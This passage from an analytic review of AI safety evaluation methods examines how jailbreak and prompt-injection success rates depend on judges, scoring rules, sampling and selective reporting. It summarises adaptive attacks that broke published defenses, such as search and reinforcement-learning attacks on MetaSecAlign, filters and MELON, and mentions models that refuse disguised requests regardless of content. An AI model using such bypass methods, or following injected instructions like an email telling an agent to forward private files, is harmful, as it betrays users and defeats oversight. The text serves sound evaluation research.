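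Published definitions of the ASR also differ, even when they share a name. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, "Top-1" means that a goal counts as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, it means the success rate of the single best transformation. The hypothetical red team described earlier, which tried 50 transformations, would have a Top-1 ASR of 40 percent under the first definition and 9 percent under the second. Papers also differ in whether they measure a transformation's success on the requests they used to choose it, as in that example, or on new ones.

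The two-part test also casts doubt on many comparisons between types of harm. If a model complies with 60 percent of requests about fraud and 30 percent of requests about weapons, the fraud requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues say the comparison would make sense if both sets were drawn from what real users ask. It would then measure how often the model complies with such requests in practice, but not which kind of harm it guards against less well.

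### Requests that violate no policy

A benchmark that labels a harmless request as harmful will wrongly count a model's answer as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks because models answered so many of them without any attack. The ASR for unaltered requests ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models, and in some categories it reached 0.8 to 0.94.

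The study used ten requests for each of 16 categories of use that large AI companies prohibit. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven would be borderline, and two would clearly be allowed.

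Many of the requests were only questions about whether the model could do something. In one of the two clearly allowed requests, the user asks whether the model can write policy proposals for a political candidate. Llama 3 responded by asking for more information, which does not violate the policy. The original study reported that political requests had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 0.80, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading. Their verdicts on the borderline requests are also open to dispute, which is a reason to settle such questions before running an attack.

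Selecting requests by outcome raises the ASR more directly. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks by generating candidates, testing them on several models and keeping those that succeeded often. This is a sensible way to collect hard test cases, but the ASR on them cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in general. The researchers also used the same two judge models to select attacks and to score the final results. If the judges wrongly counted an attack as a success during selection, they could make the same mistake in the final scoring.

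### Small and inconsistent samples

Most popular jailbreak benchmarks contain between 100 and 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, in many cases with little or no explanation of the selection. Researchers comparing a new method with an old one then have to rerun the old one on their own selection.

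Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. Twenty successes on 40 requests give a 95 percent interval of 34 to 66 percent by the exact binomial method that Beyer and colleagues use. That interval is about twice as wide as the earlier one for 150 requests.

An undisclosed choice of subset makes the reported ASR even less reliable. Suppose an attack works on exactly half of a 400-request benchmark, and a tester draws ten random subsets of 50 requests each. The highest of the ten ASRs would average about 60 percent and the lowest about 40 percent. The tester could report either one and accurately state the subset's size, and readers would not know about the other nine.

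Beyer and colleagues applied their reasoning to OpenAI's claim that its o1 model was better than rivals at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a published chart.

| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests resisted, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
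| Harmful requests resisted, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

OpenAI would need both differences to be significant to claim an improvement on both measures, but the difference for harmless requests is not. With human labels, neither difference is significant. Beyer and colleagues stress that OpenAI's larger internal tests still support its claim. Their significance tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same requests. A paired test might have given smaller p-values.

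### The same responses under different judges

In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the choice of judge had a larger effect than any other choice. They ran eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests per model, for 150 cases per attack. They scored the results with the keyword judge, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's written criteria. The table shows three of the attacks.

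| Attack | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword judge and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. Much of the difference arises because many of the translation attack's "successes" merely translated the request back into English, as found earlier. This is only a partial explanation, because neither the classifier nor Qwen3 was consistently stricter. The classifier passed many translation responses that Qwen3 rejected, but it rejected every response to the fiction attack, while Qwen3 passed more than a third of them.

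Persuasive rewording ranked first when Qwen3 was the judge, but Qwen3 had also written the persuasive versions of the requests. A model may rate responses to its own prompts more favorably, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test for this. The overall ranking of the three attacked models varied less across judges, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable under every judge.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million responses. The two judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, but by much less for others.

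The choice of judge matters less when the judges' errors cancel out. In the second set of human-labeled responses described earlier, 22 percent were real successes. Three of the six judges that Mu compared would have produced similar rates: 23 percent for JADES, 24 percent for StrongREJECT and 26 percent for JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench's rate was close even though it missed a quarter of the real successes.

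### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response using 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Half of the prompts required a verdict on each claim in the response before an overall verdict, and the rest required only an overall verdict. Within each group, half of the prompts also described the judge as an expert. Zhang worded each of the four combinations three ways.

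For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the judge's prompt. Changing only the wording, with the same structure and kind of role, moved the share by up to 20.1 percentage points. One wording described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist," a difference few authors would think to report.

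DeepSeek V3 had the widest range. The average across the six models was 13.4 points, and GPT-4.1's range was only 2.1. Rankings were fairly stable. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12 prompts, but models with similar rates often changed places. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in 84 percent of Zhang's resamples of the data.

Most of the sensitivity came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The share of responses to these requests judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the overall share ranged from about 6 to 18 percent. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark and account for about 10 of those 12 points. Leaving them out, as Beyer and colleagues did in their comparison of judges, would make the results much more stable.

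Zhang also compared judge models, but the judges received different wordings of each prompt. GLM-5, which received only the third wording, judged 14.2 percent of responses harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received only the first and second, judged 7.9 percent harmful. According to the study's main table, Sonnet judged about 17 percent harmful when it used the third wordings, so it was harsher than GLM-5 when the wording was the same.

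These results don't show which wording of the judge prompt is correct, because nobody labeled the responses by hand. Zhang concludes that benchmarks with a single judge prompt are underspecified, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inaccurate. Publishing the exact prompt would let others reproduce a benchmark's score, but only a check against human labels, like those in the previous section, could show whether the score is right.

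### Technical settings

Beyer and colleagues tested choices that look too minor to mention in a paper. They ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests, changing one detail at a time.

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| A different standard template for formatting the conversation | 85% |
| A looser filter on the characters the attack may use | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
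| Model compressed to lower numerical precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Removing the system prompt made the attack much less successful, though one might expect removing a safeguard to have the opposite effect. Testers therefore cannot assume they know whether a setting will raise or lower the success rate.

The 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 14-point range among the five versions with a system prompt is weaker evidence. It is the largest of ten possible gaps, and a simple test on 100 requests gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for ten comparisons. A paired test might be more sensitive, since every version used the same requests.

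Outright mistakes can be just as hard to see. On Llama 2 7B, failing to account for one invisible space at the start of the model's response cut GCG's attack success rate from 91 to 63 percent. A developer who used that faulty version to test a defense would have overestimated the defense's strength.

### Do testers choose with the result in view?

The reruns show that ordinary analytic choices can reverse conclusions about which attack or model is worse, but not how often researchers made those choices after seeing the results. A team that chose best-of-392 scoring in advance would have published 0.89, and so would a team that tried several scoring rules and kept the most flattering one. Some of the evidence also comes from researchers who were looking for sensitivity to these choices and naturally feature their most striking cases.

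There is some direct evidence of selection, much of it easy to see. Beyer and colleagues observe that most attack papers report results for one setting, typically the one with the highest attack success rate that the authors' resources allow. Maple and colleagues describe an attack that hides requests in computer code. It succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude 2 with one programming language and 74 percent with another. The attack paper reported results for several versions, but its abstract gave only a best-case number. Readers can correct for this kind of selection only if they use the full results instead of copying the headline number into a comparison.

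Analytic choices made after seeing the data can also make a result more accurate. Generation Exploitation excluded responses made up entirely of control symbols after finding that its judge was counting them as successful attacks. This exclusion depended on the results, but it corrected an obvious error and lowered the attack success rate of the paper's own method.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defenses, discloses two departures from its registered plan. The researchers added a pair of defenses after finding that they couldn't measure one of the planned pairs, because one defense in it had blocked every attempt by the first attack. They also reported a broader claim about refusals than the one they had registered. Both changes may be reasonable, and readers can judge them because the original plan was registered.

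If authors often published their luckiest runs, repeating their experiments under the same settings should produce lower success rates. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and tested them under settings matched as closely as possible to the originals. The new success rates differed from the published ones by typically 5.7 points in either direction, but were on average 0.26 points higher. Of the 30 attacks, 14 did worse than published.

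This is evidence against widespread large exaggeration, but weaker than it looks. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published ASR, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for faults and try again, and they kept the new version only if it did at least as well. They did not do this when an attack scored too high, which raises the average rebuilt ASR relative to the published figures. Matching the original settings also preserves any choice that favored the attack, such as an easy set of requests or a lenient judge.

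Asking researchers directly could help reveal undisclosed analytic choices. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, most admitted to some selective reporting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed a similar survey for machine learning. Respondents may not admit to everything, and some will not have noticed that they made a choice. But a survey can cover analyses that researchers ran and never published, which rerunning a published experiment cannot recover.

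## Published defenses attacked again by other researchers

Rerunning an experiment with different settings shows how much its result depended on them. Other researchers can run a harder check by trying to break a published defense themselves. This is a replication study, and it can test the published number separately from the claim that the defense is robust.

MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone, such as an email telling the agent to forward private files. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on 80 scenarios. It succeeded in 5 percent of them, which is consistent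 with the reported 2 percent in a sample that small. They then ran an attack that could revise its text over as many as 800 attempts per scenario, and it succeeded in 96 percent.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The study appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. It covered 12 defenses of four kinds: added instructions, training on examples of attacks, filters, and checks that rely on a secret. Most of the original papers reported ASRs near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The researchers adapted general methods to each defense:

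- In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts in light of the results, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a model improved through training on its own results, with 32 sessions of five attempts per case.
- In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

The researchers checked the attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. This mattered because one attacking model had raised its score by repeating a string of text. On AgentDojo, an attack succeeds if the agent takes a specific action, such as sending an email, which software can check more easily than whether a text is harmful. A separate model guided the search by scoring attempts, so the judge that guided the attack was not the final judge, as Nguyen and colleagues advise.

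The paper compares the fixed attack with the search against seven defenses on four models. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
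| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. Anyone who used it to test a new defense on that model would probably have reported an attack success rate near zero, even if the defense was useless.

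The other five defenses also failed. MetaSecAlign's ASR rose from 2 to 96 percent, as described above. The reinforcement learning attack achieved 98 percent of goals against RPO, an optimized safety prompt, and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, a training method. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training method. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that their detector, which uses a hidden test, missed almost no attacks, but the new attack bypassed it every time.

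Nasr and colleagues also made some choices that made their attack look stronger. They write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, while their search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The 1 percent comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. When Spotlighting was added to GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded only 47 percent of the time. It exceeded 90 percent in 12 of the 28 combinations of these seven defenses and four models.

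They also conclude that defenses based on added instructions are no better than having no defense. Yet Spotlighting lowered the search's attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. If the 80 scenarios are independent, the p-value is about 0.0004, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 combinations. However, the researchers ran only one search per scenario, and they found that results varied greatly between searches.

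The search could adapt, but it also had up to 800 attempts, so best-of-N scoring accounts for part of the increase over the fixed attack. Successes usually came early, after a median of 13 to 110 attempts depending on the model and defense. Repeating the fixed attack 800 times would have shown how much repetition alone contributes, but the paper includes no such test.

The contest results also depend on scoring. On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search faced, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This gives the contestants a best-of-N score, because a scenario counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, only one beat the search, with 75 percent.

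Other studies found the same pattern, though not always such high rates. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with ASRs above 50 percent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defense with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average ASR was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. The defenses that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had ASRs of up to 50 percent under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues reached higher rates against all three, although on different models. A repeat attack can therefore understate how vulnerable a defense is to a better attacker.

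### How developers come to report weak attacks

Researchers had seen the same problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defenses. Almost all the original papers had included attacks meant to be adaptive. The new attacks stayed within each paper's threat model and were simpler than the originals.

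One defense combined several different classifiers, and its developers had tested it with a standard attack that alters an image in small steps. The table shows how the defended system's accuracy fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original attack, with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
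| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A newer attack on the remaining images | 0% |

A developer could stop at any row and truthfully report the result of a recognized attack. Every attack except the one in the last row already existed when the developers published.

Developers can stop testing too early without being dishonest. If an attack on their own defense fails, they have the result they hoped for and little reason to look for a mistake in the attack. In another of the 13 cases, the developers of a speech recognition defense had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them close to the attack that later worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the developers' version because it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. After they corrected several details, the attack always succeeded.

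Researchers who attack a published defense again may also struggle to find out how its developers tested it. JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks on their jailbreak detector never succeeded. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they did not fully describe the attack's objective or release its code. The later researchers' standard attack also failed. Their next version weakened the model's refusals but did not reliably avoid detection, so they designed one that targeted the detector directly.

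For language models too, the measured success rate depends on when the attack stops. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, an AI attacker revises its approach over several rounds. Counting only the attacker's first turn, with the scenarios, attackers and scoring method unchanged, gave an attack success rate of 0 to 1 percent.

The choice of attacks can affect the measured ASR as much as tuning does. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 15 never succeeded and the average ASR was 9 percent, but one attack reached 82 percent. A developer could publish results for 15 different attacks, all with an ASR of zero. Only five of the 30 attacks reached 20 percent or more, and a developer who chose five attacks at random would have a 37 percent chance of missing all of them.

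### Chance, selection and the threat model

A robustness claim can fail for at least three reasons. The defense may have passed the original test by luck, the developers may have reported attacks that were too weak, or their threat model may have left out attackers who matter. Corrections for multiple testing address only the first problem.

Against the combination of Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign, a fixed attack succeeded in about 1 of 80 scenarios, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 5.8 percent on its success rate. If the developers had run 1,000 such tests and reported only the best result, a Bonferroni correction would raise the bound to about 15 percent. A search-based attack succeeded in 99 percent of scenarios, far above both bounds, which apply only to the fixed attack.

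Publishing every attack the developers tried would help readers detect selective reporting, but it would not show whether an untried attack would succeed. If the threat model is weak, the developers must instead either test against stronger attackers or limit their claim to weaker ones.

Results for MELON help separate these explanations. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task and flags any action the agent repeats, so it relies partly on attackers not knowing about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23 percent of the time. The search reached 76 percent when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95 percent when the attacker had its paper and code. Most of the increase therefore came from adapting and retrying, and a smaller part came from knowledge that MELON's threat model excluded.

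### Did the later attackers also select?

One genuine success is enough to refute a claim that no attack works, provided that the attack beat the real defense and the attacker stayed within the threat model. This holds even if the later attackers also searched until something worked and chose which defenses to attack, as a developer can object.

There is good evidence that these breaks were genuine. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs manually, and the developers of 12 of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 confirmed the results. Breaks of reconstructed defenses should be interpreted more cautiously. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled 51 working versions of image defenses for AI agents to attack. They warn that a successful attack on one of these is not a definitive break, since they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings.

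A better objection concerns the threat model. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. A developer who claimed only to stop attackers who lack those scores could reasonably say the search did not refute that claim. But contestants who did not know which defenses were in use also got past the filters.

Reporting only the best of ten equally good attacks, each tested on 80 scenarios, would overstate a true ASR of 50 percent by about 9 points on average. That bias could matter in a close comparison between defenses, but it cannot explain the largest changes in ASR, such as a rise from 2 to 96 percent.

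The objection is stronger against estimates of how often defenses fail. For their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from papers at leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They report every defense they initially selected, which rules out dropping any that withstood attack. But because the sample was not random, breaking all 13 does not show, as it would for a random sample, that at least 79 percent of such defenses can be broken, with 95 percent confidence.

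Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses, which make an agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted material. They explain that their attacks would be guaranteed to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, and that the defenses suit only some tasks. Both points are reasonable, but the omission makes 12 breaks out of 12 a poor estimate of how often defenses fail overall. If they had included the three omitted defenses they name and all three had held, the figure would have been 12 out of 15.

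Publication adds another bias. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers seldom consider breaking a single defense a contribution, so attack papers tend to break several at once. A team whose attack fails has even less to publish. Many defenses are also hard to test. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might describe image defenses and narrowed them to 211 distinct defenses with public code, but could get only 46 papers' code to run. More than thirty published image defenses have failed under later attack, but nobody knows how many others would survive one.

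Testing a complete set of defenses gives a better estimate of how often they fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defenses at one conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly. If the nine are treated as a sample of similar defenses, the 95 percent interval for the share broken at least partly is 40 to 97 percent. The 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies share an author, Carlini, so they are not fully independent replications.

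### Fixed suites of attacks

Testing every defense against the same fixed suite of attacks prevents developers from choosing weak ones, but researchers can still choose the suite. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 13 attacks on five defenses, while *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assembled 19 attacks and 29 defenses. Attacks with the same name can also differ greatly in strength. The GCG attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) consists of five ready-made pieces of text, whereas the usual version runs a long search against the model under attack. CASCADE adopts common rules for comparing defenses partly because attack budgets vary so much between studies.

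The reported attack success rate also depends on how results from different attacks are combined. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on two models with 100 harmful requests and 11 attacks that disguise the request. Against the best single filter, the average attack succeeded on 17 to 20 percent of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 66 percent of requests for one model and 82 percent for the other. Developers who report only the average may greatly underestimate how often an attacker who can try all 11 would succeed.

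A fixed suite of attacks also lets developers tune a defense to the test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any known attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. For example, HarmBench's developers trained a model, R2D2, to resist the GCG attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100 percent attack success rate against R2D2 with a different attack, as judged by GPT-4.

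Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep their attacks private, partly because this makes tuning to them harder. The benchmark applies 12 known attacks to 264 harmful requests, although the published results omit one attack because of a problem with the judge. Across eight open models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1 percent without an attack to 18.7 percent with one. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, but the researchers also suggest that they may recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of the request, or fail to understand the altered requests. Keeping the attacks secret does not show which explanation is correct, and outsiders cannot easily check the attacks.

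Fixed suites are useful for comparing defenses and catching regressions, but they cannot replace adaptive testing. AutoAttack, a strong automated suite for image classifiers, only partly broke two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### Held-out attacks and defenses that survived

Researchers can guard against tuning by testing a defense on types of attack that they left out of its training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained one version of its jailbreak defense on plain harmful requests alone. That version rejected 96.4 percent of attacks, compared with 96.6 percent for a version also trained on two families of jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the defense does more than memorize its training attacks, but the attacks in this comparison were not designed to beat it.

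The number of attack families limits what such a test can establish. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's system prompt. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks. But even if the four were a random sample of all families, catching all four would be compatible with up to 53 percent of new families getting through. Published families may also be unrepresentative because, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out, skilled attackers may never disclose their successes.

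Held-out attacks may also resemble the training attacks in ways the researchers did not intend. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) tests a defense on attacks with unfamiliar structures, but the sampled test attacks all put the misleading text after the request, as did 97 percent of the training attacks. The researchers disclose this. They also disclose adding their main measure and a guided search, which together made the test harder, after they had seen the first test results.

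A stronger design combines new attacks with adaptation. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines attacks separately for each defense and also tests attacks developed against another agent, without further tuning. Comparing the results shows how much protection depends on the attacker being unable to practice on the target.

Some defenses have survived adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an output filter written in ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks came from one evolving search, so they were not independent trials. The task also suits a filter because the developer knows exactly which secrets to block, whereas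 harmful advice can take too many forms to list.

When researchers attack a published defense, their result applies only to the version they attacked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank three outside organizations for testing various versions of their jailbreak defense. A developer who changes a defense after such a test needs evidence that the new version is at least as strong.

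The teams behind the two image defenses that held up in the study by Athalye and colleagues had made modest claims, and neither had said that attacks would always fail. Both defenses trained classifiers on adversarial examples. One still classified 47 percent of attacked images correctly. The other classified 15 percent correctly under a weaker attack, close to the 16 percent its developers had reported.

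## Preregistration: results in psychology and trials with language models

Many of the problems described so far come from decisions that people make after seeing results. Developers stop strengthening an attack once it fails, and attackers report the version that did best. With preregistration, a team publishes a time-stamped plan of its hypotheses, data and analysis before it knows the results, so readers can compare the report with the plan. A detailed plan also partly answers Gelman and Loken's objection, because it commits the analyst to one analysis whatever the data show.

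Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s, after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes one large project in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36 percent of the replications did. Effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

### The evidence from psychology

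Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how ordinary choices in collecting and analyzing data could produce findings that don't replicate. They simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect and gave an imaginary researcher up to four such choices. The table shows how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

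| Choice open to the researcher | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for sex, or test whether the effect differs by sex | 11.7% |
| Compare all three conditions, or drop one | 12.6% |
| All four choices | 60.7% |

If the four choices were independent risks, the combined rate would be about 36 percent. It is 60.7 percent because the researcher can pair each outcome measure with each sample size, adjustment and set of conditions. The simulated researcher tries every combination, though, so this rate is not an estimate of how many published findings are false.

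Analysts also disagree when they aren't seeking a particular result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players to almost three times the odds, and 20 of the teams found a significant effect. Preregistration would not have removed this disagreement, since each team could have registered a different analysis and reached a different estimate.

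The most striking evidence for early commitment comes from Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

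The comparison was not randomized, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt. More than half of these reports were replications, which often test doubtful findings. Replications cannot explain the whole gap, because only half of the Registered Reports on new questions had positive results. But a Registered Report also guarantees publication, so the gap may come as much from null results getting published as from researchers having less freedom in their analysis.

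Preregistration without that guarantee has weaker support. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included power calculations. The researchers did not find that preregistered studies had fewer positive results or smaller effects, although Vaccaro cites the paper as evidence that they do.

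One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed departure, usually in the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis. These researchers adopted preregistration early, and practice may have improved since.

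Critics of preregistration mainly object that a plan cannot make a weak test strong. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues, 2020) argues that preregistration does not repair a poor theory or a poor link between theory and test. A developer could preregister the fixed attack that never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even without a defense, follow the plan and report an attack success rate of zero. Supporters accept the point. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn later called preregistration a game changer, but neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science.

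### Specification curves

A preregistered plan commits researchers to one analysis but doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. Researchers can check this with a specification curve. They list the defensible combinations of analytic choices, run all of them, and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice.

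Because all the estimates come from the same data, 90 significant results out of 100 are not 90 separate pieces of evidence. The analyst can test the whole curve by shuffling the treatment labels many times, redrawing the curve each time, and counting how often a shuffled curve is at least as extreme as the original.

Anchoring is the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates toward it. Vaccaro drew a curve for anchoring in language models from 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

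However, only the rule for outliers is purely an analytic choice. Models and questions may really differ in how strongly they produce anchoring, and if so, much of the spread is a finding rather than a sign of unreliable methods. A red team's curve would have the same problem if it mixed tests with one attempt per goal and tests with 100, because these estimate different quantities. It would be more useful to set the number of attempts and the attacker's access according to the threat model, then vary only the choices that remain open, such as the judge, the wording of its instructions and the exclusions.

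Gringras applied specification curves to the scaffold study described earlier. Scaffolds are software that breaks up or reviews a model's work. In the preregistered plan, Gringras listed 29 analytic choices and promised 1,000 to 2,000 specifications with 500 shuffles. The paper's main curve has 18 specifications and varies three choices: which benchmarks are included, which models are included, and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe. A broader exploratory curve has 384 specifications and varies nine choices.

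The main result was stable. A scaffold that splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications of the main curve, and in 233 of the 256 specifications that covered it in the broader curve. Results conflicted for another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer. On average, it reduced safety slightly but significantly in the main analysis, while 74 percent of specifications in the broader curve showed a significant improvement. Reporting only one of these analyses would have hidden the conflict.

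Neither curve includes the promised shuffling test, and Gringras cautions that counting significant specifications does not replace it. A curve also cannot reveal a mistake that every specification shares. Gringras first calculated the uncertainty in the main curve without accounting for the reuse of test questions. Correcting this changed 13 of the 54 results from nonsignificant to significant.

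### What one safety study's plan could and could not prevent

Gringras planned to have a language model judge whether responses were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword scorer. On 11,622 responses, agreement between the two scorers was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gringras later rescored the responses as planned and compared five exploratory findings under both methods. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it showed a 14.2-point decline for DeepSeek V3.2, where the planned judge showed a 3.6-point rise.

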